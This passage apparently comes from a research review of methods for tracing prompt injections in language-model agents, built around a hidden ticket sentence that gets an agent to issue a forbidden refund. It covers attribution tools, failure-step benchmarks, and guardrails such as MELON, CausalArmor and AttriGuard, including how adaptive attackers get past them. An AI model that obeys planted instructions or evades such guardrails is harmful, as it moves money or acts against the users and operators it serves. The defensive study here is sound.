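Removing the top-ranked passages and rerunning the model is a better test of their effect than the ranking alone. When researchers planted an instruction three times in each Wikipedia document, the attack succeeded 77 percent of the time. After they deleted the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it succeeded 1 percent of the time, which is good evidence that the deleted text produced most of the wrong answers.

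### Looking for the instruction itself

An investigator could also ignore the output and look for text that resembles an injection. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with DataSentinel, a detector that asks a specially trained model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it.

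PromptLocate has three steps:

1. It cuts the text into segments, starting a new one wherever two neighbouring words are sufficiently different in meaning.
2. It finds the shortest opening stretch of the text that sets off the detector and marks the last segment of that stretch as part of an injected instruction. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector finds nothing.
3. It looks for material that came with the instruction, such as a false review for the model to summarize. It marks segments after an instruction as injected if their presence makes the rest of the text less predictable to a small language model.

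PromptLocate makes up for an unreliable detector by testing longer and longer stretches of text. In one test, the detector missed 63 percent of the contaminated segments even after training on segments, but PromptLocate's output still matched the injected text almost completely. PromptLocate took about 11 seconds per sample. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools, removing the text it found reduced the attack success rate from 65 percent to zero in banking tasks and from 92 to 5 percent in tasks on the messaging service Slack.

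Jia and colleagues also found PromptLocate much more accurate than leave-one-out, Shapley values and scoring each segment alone. They point out that it is hard to choose a score above which a passage counts as injected. Scores also become less informative when the injection disrupts the model's work without making it do what the attacker wanted.

PromptLocate can find an injection that had no effect. In one experiment, the researchers hid an injection in three of the ten reviews for each of 30 products. One version of the attack changed the summary for only 30 percent of the products, but PromptLocate missed just 2 percent of the contaminated reviews. Finding the injection helps an investigator trace the malicious reviewer, but it establishes only that an injection was present, which is the easiest claim to make about the kettle refund.

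PromptLocate may also be less suitable for long contexts. Wang and colleagues ran it on their documents with planted instructions and found that 93 percent of the tokens it marked on the Wikipedia set were clean. They were testing a competitor's method, but their suggested explanation, that nobody had trained the detector on long texts, is plausible. *LongPIBench* (2026) likewise reports that current defences fail systematically when the injection is a small part of a long input.

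Combining the two approaches may work better. In the AttnTrace paper's experiments, DataSentinel flagged every clean document as malicious when it ran on whole documents. When it ran on only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6 percent of the clean documents and missed up to 21 percent of the attacks, depending on the type of attack.

### When the agent has restated the text

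The hidden sentence may also influence the agent through something the agent wrote earlier. Suppose the agent reads the ticket, writes a note that the customer qualifies for a refund, and then calls the refund tool. If the investigator deletes the hidden sentence but leaves the note in the context, the probability of the refund call may hardly change, because the note already supports it.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this provenance collapse in *Tokengeist*. In one of their examples, an airline's agent tells a customer that his travel insurance will provide a full refund. That claim depended on an earlier decision by the agent, which depended on the customer's health problem and an insurance record. A single attention-based search gave its highest score to a tool result that confirmed the booking had been cancelled but contained nothing about insurance.

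Tokengeist finds up to three earlier turns that best account for a claim, then repeats the search for any of those turns that the agent wrote. If it reaches a tool result, it goes back to the agent's call to that tool and looks for what prompted the call. It stops at text from the user or the system prompt. In airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18 to 87 percent on average with two attention-based scoring methods. With AttnTrace scoring and Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the share rose from 36 to 77 percent, though AttnTrace was worse at recovering how the turns were connected.

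The benchmark uses ordinary support conversations. Language models produced its answer key, and people checked a small part of it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with this key, not with what happened inside the model. An investigator would also have to change where the search stops, because Tokengeist treats a tool result as a step on the way to an earlier request. It would trace a malicious ticket back to the employee who asked the agent to open it.

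### When the model is closed

Many companies build agents on closed models, which don't expose attention weights and may not expose the probability of a given output. For these models, Wang and colleagues adapted TracLLM to generate a new answer from each reduced context and measure how many words and phrases it shares with the original. In tests on GPT-4o-mini with three planted instructions, this method found 90 percent of the malicious passages. But generating new answers introduces randomness that scoring a recorded output avoids, so a single new answer is weak evidence about the removed passages.

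Alternatively, an open model can read the closed model's context and output. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a substitute for GPT-5, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. AttnTrace found between 88 and 92 percent of the malicious passages, almost the same as the 93 percent it found when Llama had written the output itself. They also had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden request for praise, and the review strongly recommended acceptance. Using Llama again as the substitute, AttnTrace ranked the passage with the hidden request first in 36 seconds.

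The substitute may have succeeded largely because the tests were easy. If an instruction contains a strange answer and the output repeats it, almost any model that reads both can connect them. The kettle refund is less clear, because the shop's closed model might have ignored the hidden sentence and granted the refund after misreading the purchase date. In that case, Llama could still rank the hidden sentence first, since it demands a refund and a refund followed, even though it had no effect on the shop's model.

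Tang and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found that their scoring methods ranked in the same order whether a model traced its own text or another model's. This supports using a substitute to choose between methods, but it doesn't show that the substitute identifies what influenced the original model in a particular case. To find that out, the shop would have to replay the ticket on the original model with and without the suspect passage. Testing a short list of five passages takes far fewer replays than testing every passage in the context.

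## Which step of an agent's run was decisive?

Finding the text behind the kettle refund still leaves open where in its run the agent went wrong. The shop needs to know this before it can decide what to repair or where to add a check. Suppose the recorded run had five steps:

1. The agent fetched the ticket, which contained the hidden sentence.
2. It looked up the order and received a purchase date 70 days in the past.
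3. It wrote a note that the customer qualified for a refund.
4. It called the refund tool.
5. It wrote the customer a confirmation.

The refund call at step 4 moved the money, but the agent was almost certain to make that call once the note was in its context. Shah describes blaming the call in a case like this as a category error, because it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

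An error can occur several steps before its result becomes visible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, but the wrong answer first appeared at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

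### The Who&When benchmark

The film example comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Algorithm-generated teams produced 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps, and hand-built teams produced the other 58, which average about 52. Annotators labelled each run with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a plain-language reason. The decisive step is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. A model acting as judge reads the record of a run and tries to identify the same agent and step.

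Shah gives the best step-level accuracy on this benchmark as about 14 percent, which Mahale points out is an average over four sets of conditions. These appear to be the two groups of runs, each judged with and without the correct answer to the task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the benchmark's best original results were about 25 percent on the algorithm-generated runs and 9 percent on the hand-built ones.

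Later systems do much better. Deng and colleagues tested the original methods and their own, DeFA, with three 2026 models on all 184 runs. DeFA first works out which earlier results each step used. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing the decisive one. The table shows the results with GLM-5.2, the model with which DeFA scored highest.

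| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole record at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Judge reads step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Judge repeatedly halves the record | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

A newer model therefore improved the simplest method only a little, while a better procedure helped a great deal. But the simplest method was nearly as good as DeFA at getting within three steps of the decisive one. In 29 percent of runs, it missed by exactly one step. A judge could make this kind of error by naming the refund call instead of the note before it, or by miscounting the steps. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may not mind the error, but it matters to someone who must identify the agent at fault.

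Naagarajan and Streif compared published results with rules that use nothing from the run's contents. Always naming the first step is correct for 15.9 percent of the algorithm-generated runs, and always naming the last is correct for 12.1 percent of the hand-built ones. The benchmark's best original judge did worse than the last-step rule on the hand-built runs. It did better than the first-step rule on the algorithm-generated runs, but the margin could be due to chance. Some later systems clearly beat these rules. RAFFLES reached 51.6 percent on the algorithm-generated runs, and CHIEF reached 29.3 percent on the hand-built ones.

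*AgenTracer* describes a small model trained for this task on failures that its developers labelled by replaying runs and planting errors. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, the model scored up to 42.9 percent on the algorithm-generated runs. It scored 20.7 percent on the hand-built ones, where its lead over always naming the last step was too small to rule out chance.

Planted errors are also easier for a judge to find. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, inserts one error into each recorded run, so the error's location is known. On 300 of its runs, DeFA identified the exact step 80.3 percent of the time, and even the judge that read the whole run at once did so 69.7 percent of the time.

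### Failures with no decisive step

All these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif tested this assumption on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11 percent) had such a change. In most of the others, the agent had stopped early or passed the customer to a human while the right result was still possible.

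For those runs, the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. That point is usually near the end, so a rule that always names the last step was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on the sets where giving up was common. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. They also cite the TRAIL benchmark, in which annotators marked more than one error in 81 percent of 143 runs.

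Different definitions of "decisive" select different steps in the kettle refund. The τ-bench test would select the refund call at step 4, because it changed the database, while the note at step 3 changed nothing outside the agent. Who&When's definition would select the note, as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have prevented the refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third possibility, the origin of the failure, which is the earliest step where the run left a correct course in a way that led to the failure. According to the paper, the origin may differ from the decisive step.

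A judge that only reads the record can't check any of these definitions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers define the decisive step by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but often identify it by reading a finished run. They cite a study of agent failures in which one common fault, inadequate checking of results, also appeared frequently in successful runs, so finding that fault in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

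### Redrawing one decision

Shah's replay software, Causal Agent Replay, can also test a step by having the agent redo it. It keeps the recorded run up to that step, lets the same model continue from there many times, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome. The hidden sentence stays in the ticket in every run, so the experiment measures how much the outcome depended on the agent's choice at that step, not the effect of the sentence.

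Suppose the agent decides in favour of a refund on 20 percent of runs, and only the note at step 3 varies. The other four steps are fully determined by what came before them.

| Step redrawn | Runs ending in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the ticket | 20% | −0.80 |
| 2. Look up the order | 20% | −0.80 |
| 3. Write the note | 20% | −0.80 |
| 4. Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| 5. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

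Steps 1 and 2 appear to matter as much as the note, even though the agent fetches the same ticket and looks up the same order every time. This is because an agent that restarts at step 1 or 2 also has to decide step 3 again. Shah calls this a confound of the method and concludes that the size of an effect can't be used to locate the cause.

His solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example that step is the note, and redoing any later step does not rescue the run.

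The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of replays. Suppose that on 5 percent of runs the agent writes the note but then doesn't call the refund tool. The call then has an effect of −0.05. With 20 replays, the interval for that effect would usually include zero, and the rule would select the note. With several hundred, the interval would exclude zero and the rule would select the call, even though the agent hadn't changed. The shop could ignore effects below some minimum size, but it would have to choose that minimum.

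Redrawing a step is least informative about injections that work every time. If the hidden sentence made the agent write the same note on every run, redrawing step 3 would never change anything, and its effect would come out as zero. Mahale warns that redrawing can't measure a step whose outcome is already fixed. He recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the action, since if it never did, a zero effect means that nothing was measured. An investigator could detect such an injection by replacing the ticket.

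### Two errors that needed each other

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the agent issues the refund only if it misreads the purchase date and also obeys the hidden sentence. If the investigator corrects one mistake and keeps the other, the agent no longer issues the refund, so each mistake looks fully responsible. If the investigator instead reruns both steps and the agent usually gets them right, the refund is already rare, so correcting either step makes little difference and neither looks important.

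Shah handles this with Shapley values, which here divide the credit among steps instead of passages of text. He tested them on an artificial model with three steps, where the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. The true total of 0.91 that he reports implies that each of those steps goes wrong on 30 percent of redraws. The outcome is then bad 9 percent of the time if both steps are redrawn, 30 percent if one keeps its recorded error, and always if both do. Each step's share is

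$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.09)+(1-0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

The first difference is how much one error adds to the chance of a bad outcome when the other step is redrawn, and the second is how much it adds when the other error is kept. The two shares add up to 0.91, the difference between a 9 percent chance of a bad outcome and a certain one. In the simulation, Shah's software estimated the two shares as 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step's share as about zero, for a total of 0.909.

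Redrawing one step at a time gives effects that add up to too much. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first step gets an effect of 0.91 in size, which is the full amount to be explained. The second step gets another 0.70, bringing the total to 1.61.

As with passages of text, there are usually too many combinations to try them all, so the software samples random orders of the steps. Some combinations of kept and redrawn steps also produce very odd behaviour. In the kettle run, if the software redraws the note but keeps the refund call, the agent may write that the customer doesn't qualify and then refund him anyway.

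### Keeping the original randomness

Mahale's September 2026 paper proposes another way to remove the confound. An investigator resamples one step but reuses the recorded run's random numbers for all later steps. If the resampled step was irrelevant, the later steps will come out exactly as before. This method is a coupling, so it has the difficulties that any coupling has once two contexts differ.

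He compared the two approaches on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1. The first and third are coin tosses that affect nothing. The second, which he calls the retrieval, is a coin toss that matters. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value 90 percent of the time and produces the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is

$$y = 0.5\,a_{\text{retrieval}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{call}}$$

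In the recorded run, the retrieval produced 1 and the call copied it, so the outcome was 1.

| Step | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing the first irrelevant step also tosses the retrieval's coin again, so the average outcome falls to 0.5, just as it does when the retrieval itself is redrawn. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal on every run of the chain, so no threshold on effect size could separate the irrelevant step from the decisive one. With the original randomness, both irrelevant steps score exactly zero.

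The last column separates a step's direct effect from its effect through later steps. To find the retrieval's direct effect, Mahale redraws the retrieval but holds the tool call at its recorded value of 1. The average outcome is then 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 of the retrieval's total effect passes through the call. Mahale acknowledges that the estimate relies partly on runs that would rarely happen, because when the redrawn retrieval is 0, the chain would produce a call of 1 only one time in ten.

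The decisive step can also score zero. On about one run in ten, the tool call contradicts the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval is 1 and the call is 0, so the outcome is 0.5. If a redraw changes the retrieval to 0, the call keeps its original random number, so it contradicts the retrieval again and becomes 1, and the outcome stays at 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. More replays wouldn't reveal the mistake, and neither would fresh randomness, which also gives zero on these runs.

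The two influences cancel exactly only because their weights are equal. Mahale tried five other pairs of weights and found no exact zeros. But with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the effect on such a run would be only 0.1 in size, small enough for an investigator to overlook.

Opposing influences may be common in agents that check their own work. In Mahale's example, a retrieval supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. Similarly, a hidden sentence that demands a refund could also alert the agent to a possible attack. In one of Mahale's calculations, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of 0.40 through a later step, for a total of 0.30. The share passing through the later step is 0.40 divided by 0.30, or 133 percent.

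### Why the two rules disagree

Mahale applied both rules to 60 simulated runs of his chain. Shah's point-of-commitment rule selected the tool call every time. Mahale's own rule, which picks the step with the largest effect under the original randomness, selected the retrieval in 52 runs. In the other eight, the call had presumably contradicted the retrieval. He doesn't conclude that Shah's rule is wrong, because it locates the point where the outcome became inevitable, while his own locates the step whose action made the difference.

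Still, the result is a problem for Shah's original argument that the step carrying out a harmful action is the wrong one to blame, because his rule selected that step on all 60 runs. The tool call had a small chance of departing from the retrieval, which gave it a small effect of its own. A real refund call probably has some such chance too, so with enough replays the rule could often select the call.

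The shop might use both answers. To prevent another forbidden refund, it could add a guardrail (a check outside the model that can block an action) just before the last point at which the run's outcome is still undecided. To repair the agent, its developers need to know that the note was wrong and why.

Neither answer shows whether the customer's hidden sentence was responsible, because both methods identify something the agent did. Shah's software displays the context in which the agent made the selected decision, and in his example that context includes the injection. The shop would still need replays with and without the sentence, but knowing the step makes them shorter, since they can start there and only need to run until the refund.

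### From constructed models to working agents

Shah and Mahale both tested their methods on constructed models, where they knew the right answer because they had planted the cause. These tests show that the calculations work on those models, but not that either rule finds the right step in a deployed agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah used only two synthetic models and reported no figure for how often his replays matched the recorded actions. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether companies' records identify the steps that mattered, but he published the plan without running it because he had no live system to study.

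Even the original situation can be hard to restore correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times and continued from there with a fixed script instead of a model. In one set of tests, the restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, so all copies of a state diverged from the original run in the same way. When the researchers also saved that position, all 24 matched the original.

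An investigator who compared the replays only with each other would have missed this error. The error may not always matter, since the final result was the same in every case. The test didn't measure how a model would have reacted to the different tool failures.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replayed runs of real language-model agents in a simulated back office for an online retailer. A second model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the office to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtracts the placebo's success rate from the replacement's. This keeps the replacement from being credited with runs that would have succeeded anyway on another try.

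Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. No model could repair 5 of the failures. Making a strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so this shortcut, which works on τ-bench, doesn't work here.

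These scores measure whether intervening at a step repairs the run, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that such a step need not be the earliest cause of the failure. In the kettle run, replacing the refund call with a refusal would prevent the refund just as well as correcting the note. The agents they studied had also made ordinary mistakes in complicated tasks, without anyone trying to hijack them.

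The experiment also left out most failures that happen only occasionally. Of 124 ordinary failures, Canale and Soulis kept the 78 in which the agent failed at least two of three attempts. They then dropped 16 of those because the agent succeeded too often when replayed from a point within the run. An agent that issued the kettle refund on only 20 percent of runs would probably not have qualified.

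## Can an agent check what caused an action before taking it?

The replays described so far happen after a run has ended, when the shop has already paid the refund. A guardrail could run a similar experiment after the agent proposes a refund call but before the software carries it out. If the proposal depended on an outsider's text instead of the employee's request, the guardrail would stop the call.

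Unlike a filter, such a guardrail wouldn't need to recognize an attack by its wording. In tests by He and colleagues, injections posing as messages from the user succeeded 26 to 28 percent of the time against a Gemini 2.5 agent protected by DataSentinel, the detector inside PromptLocate. With no defence, they succeeded 33 percent of the time.

### Hiding the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents an early guardrail of this kind. At each step, MELON has the agent act twice on the same tool results, once with the user's task and once with only a neutral request to summarize the material and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent proposes the same tool call both times, the call doesn't seem to depend on what the user wanted, and MELON stops the run. If the agent proposes the kettle refund even without the employee's request, the proposal probably came from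 the ticket.

An agent often obeys a planted instruction sooner in the second version, because it has no other work to do. MELON therefore keeps every call from that version and compares each new call in the real run with the whole list. It compares calls by meaning, since two emails to the same address may have different subject lines. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four attacks from 16 percent to 0.24 percent, but it needed about twice as many model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 80 percent to 68 percent.

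Nine of the 97 attack-free runs set off a false alarm. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks, because nobody had verified the instructions. That is fair, but the agent would also refuse to work through a list the user had written himself.

### Comparing sources of support

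Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence with leave-one-out scores. CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message or moving money, and leaves searches alone. When the agent proposes a privileged action, the guardrail scores the user's request and each untrusted passage. It divides these scores by the number of tokens in the call so that long calls don't get larger ones. It then flags a passage $S$ if

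$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_S$ is the passage's support for the call, $\bar{\Delta}_U$ is the support from the user's request, and $\tau$ is a margin that the developer chooses. With $\tau$ at zero, CausalArmor flags a passage only if it supports the call more than the request does. A larger $\tau$ makes it flag more passages.

After flagging a passage, CausalArmor has another model rewrite it to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. It also hides any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the passage, because the agent may have restated the injection there. The agent then chooses its action again. In one test, a landlord's letter about a rent increase also contained a planted demand for a payment. The guardrail cleaned the letter, but the agent had already accepted the demand in its notes, and it later sent the money. When the notes were hidden,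 it went back to dealing with the rent. Across all the tests, leaving the notes visible raised the average attack success rate from 0.29 to 1.75 percent.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a small open model, calculates the scores in place of the agent's own model. Kim and colleagues judged such substitutes by whether the whole guardrail stopped attacks, and found that it did so almost perfectly when the substitute had more than 12 billion parameters. Stopping attacks may be enough for a guardrail, even if the substitute doesn't identify what influenced the agent's model.

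The table gives results for AgentDojo's standard attack with $\tau$ set to zero. Each pair of figures shows the rate without CausalArmor and then with it.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Time on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times as long |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times as long |
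| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times as long |

Claude and Gemini 3 Pro already resisted most of these attacks without CausalArmor, and adding it lowered the share of ordinary tasks they completed by 6 to 7 percentage points. For a company whose agent rarely meets an injection, the lost work could outweigh the added safety. The case for the guardrail is stronger against a more capable attacker. In one test, an attacking model could read the conversation in a simulated shop and rewrite the product catalogue. CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9 to 3.7 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73.6 to 71.0 percent.

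Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the number of harmful actions available. The term $\beta$ is the log-probability lead of the right action over any harmful one when the flagged passages are absent, and $\gamma$ is how much the cleaned passages add to that lead. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and a $\beta+\gamma$ of 10, the limit is 0.23 percent. But the proof assumes that $\gamma$ is positive, meaning that the cleaning worked, which is much of what a buyer would want proved.

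### Weakening the text's commands

Deleting a passage removes its facts along with its instructions. An agent that has to pay a bill can't do so without the amount, however honest the bill is. AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, therefore keeps outside text in the context but rewrites it so that it has less power to command. A second model can apply up to three kinds of rewriting:

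1. It turns structured data into plain sentences, because agents are prone to act on anything that looks like a tool call.
2. It turns direct address into report. A demand to refund the customer becomes a statement that, according to the ticket, the customer should get a refund.
3. It weakens claimed reasons. If the ticket claims that a refund is necessary to close the case, the new version only mentions that the ticket considers a refund relevant.

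By default, AttriGuard uses the first two. The agent then repeats its current step with the rewritten text. If the agent proposes the call again, the software executes it. If not, the agent gets an empty result with a warning about a possible injection and a reminder of the user's task.

In the ideal version of this test, the guardrail would measure what He and colleagues call the control effect of outside text on a call $c$:

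$$CE(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the call with the original text and $p^{(0)}(c)$ its probability when the text supplies only information. This has the same form as a leave-one-out score, with weakened text in place of missing text. So that it also works with closed models, AttriGuard repeats the step once and checks whether the call survives. If weakening the kettle ticket reduced the probability of a refund from 20 to 2 percent, the refund call would survive about one repeat in 50.

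A second run that started from the beginning could also diverge from the first for reasons unrelated to the ticket. AttriGuard prevents this by copying the agent's earlier actions into the second run and changing only the outside text, a technique called teacher forcing. The agent's actions can then differ only at the current step.

This fixed history may have a drawback, because the agent's actions include any reasoning it wrote alongside its tool calls. A note that the customer qualified for a refund, for example, would stay unchanged in the second run. CausalArmor hides such notes for this reason. AttriGuard's results suggest that the problem didn't arise often in the benchmark tasks.

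AttriGuard also has to tolerate harmless variation in wording. It first checks whether the repeated step includes a call to the same tool, and blocks the original call if it doesn't. If the arguments of the two calls match exactly, apart from formatting, the original goes ahead. Otherwise, another model reads the user's task and both calls to decide whether the original is consistent with the task. A confirmation email should pass if only the greeting differs, but not if the recipient does. On GPT-4.1-mini, requiring an exact match every time reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.6 to 64.7 percent.

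Across four models and four fixed attacks on AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by about 3 percent. It used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long. The drop was much larger for Llama 3.3 on ordinary travel tasks, where the share completed fell by roughly 20 percent. Those tasks can need as many as 18 tool calls, and each call has to pass its own test. Even if each legitimate call had a 99 percent chance of passing, a task with 18 calls would have a 17 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. Instead of blocking a suspicious call, the guardrail could consult the user, as He and colleagues suggest.

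### Attacks adapted to the guardrail

A guardrail that stops every fixed attack may still fail once attackers know how it works. To test this, He et al. chose 61 cases at random and gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the guardrail and 200 attempts per case. The table shows the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |
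| PromptArmor, a model that removes instructions from outside text | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| PIGuard, a trained classifier | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |
| MetaSecAlign, further training of the model | not tested | 24.6% |

MELON and PromptArmor had stopped every fixed attack on the same 61 cases with Gemini. Raising the limit to 500 attempts increased the attacker's success rate to 90.2 percent against MELON but left it at 6.6 percent against AttriGuard. AttriGuard's developers ran this test themselves and used all three kinds of rewriting, which is stricter than the default. The 6.6 percent is only 4 of 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 percent, but AttriGuard's lead over the other defences on Gemini is still too large to be luck.

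Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. Visiting a website can seem like a reasonable part of many tasks, so the agent may do it even without a command from the injected text. He et al. say the attribution is correct in such cases, because the action overlaps with what the user may plausibly have authorized.

### Same payment, different source

All three guardrails rest on the premise that a legitimate action comes mainly from the user's request and a hijacked one from outside text. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested that premise in *Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026). In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the request doesn't include Alice's account number, the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The lookup result must then influence the payment, but the user still chose the recipient, and the tool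 gained no authority to choose a different one.

The researchers built 24 cases on this pattern, which involved payments, emails, calendar invitations and adding people to Slack. Each case had one version in which the user supplied a necessary value and another in which a legitimate tool supplied the same value. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect were identical. Two models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, then calculated the margin that CausalArmor relies on, the support from the user's request minus the support from untrusted text. (No code was available for CausalArmor, so the researchers rebuilt this score from the published description.)

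A lower margin looks more like an attack. Moving the value from the request to the tool result lowered the margin in all 24 cases with both models. The table gives the average changes.

| Model | Support from the request | Support from the tool result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | −0.43 | +0.75 | −1.18 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.53 | +0.48 | −1.01 |

The score correctly measured influence, since almost all of the change came from the value that had moved. At CausalArmor's default setting, moving that value changed the verdict from allowed to flagged in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

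The researchers then replaced the authorized action with an unauthorized one that used the same tool, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. This lowered the average margin by a further 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the score does contain some information about attacks. But the harmless change had moved the margin roughly twice as far, and no threshold cleanly separated the two kinds of action. A threshold low enough never to flag an authorized action caught only 25 percent of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5 percent with Gemma.

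These cases are artificial, but the pattern also appears in AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 privileged actions from 25 of these tasks. The user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75 percent of the actions where the user had stated the necessary value, but in only 17 percent of those where the agent had to find it. The sample is small, and it doesn't show how common such tasks are in real products.

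This kind of test works poorly for a support agent, because the agent nearly always has to read a ticket to find out what to do. Suppose a second customer sends an honest ticket about a kettle he bought 10 days ago. The probabilities in this table are invented. CausalArmor treats each tool result as a single passage, so it measures the hidden sentence and the visible complaint together.

| | Ticket with the hidden sentence | Honest ticket |
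|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refund call | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the employee's request | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Probability without the ticket | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Support from the request | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Support from the ticket | 5.3 | 6.8 |

The refund that policy allows has the lower margin, because an agent with no complaint to answer would almost never issue one. (The two refund calls are the same length, so dividing by the number of tokens wouldn't change the comparison.)

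A false alarm in CausalArmor doesn't have to stop the task, because the guardrail cleans the passage and has the agent try again. In the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered cleaning, which took about 2.4 seconds each time. This may be how CausalArmor preserves most ordinary work even though its score often misclassifies that work as an attack.

### Why AttriGuard blocked so many authorized calls

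Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on the 24 cases in which outside text contradicted the user's request. For each case, they submitted the authorized call and the unauthorized call ten times.

| | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 240 | 240 |
| Allowed at once after an exact match | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 | 86 |
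| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judging model blocked 85 percent of the unauthorized calls it reviewed and 66 percent of the authorized ones. But it reviewed fewer unauthorized calls, because a call that exactly matches the repeated step's output passes without review, and the repeated step often produced the unauthorized call. When it produced a payment to Mallory, a proposed payment to Mallory matched and went through, while a proposed payment to Alice didn't match and went to the judge. The obvious explanation is that the contradicting text could still steer the agent after rewriting, though Ahad and colleagues caution that their data don't establish this.

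The difference in totals could also be due to chance. There were only 24 separate cases, and the 95 percent interval runs from 36 points fewer blocks on unauthorized calls than on authorized ones to 15 points more. The test shows that AttriGuard failed to reliably separate authorized from unauthorized calls, but not that it blocks authorized calls more often.

AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the text that influenced an action and has a model judge it against written rules, had similar trouble. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorized actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, even though a stranger's objection to a payment doesn't change whether the user authorized it.

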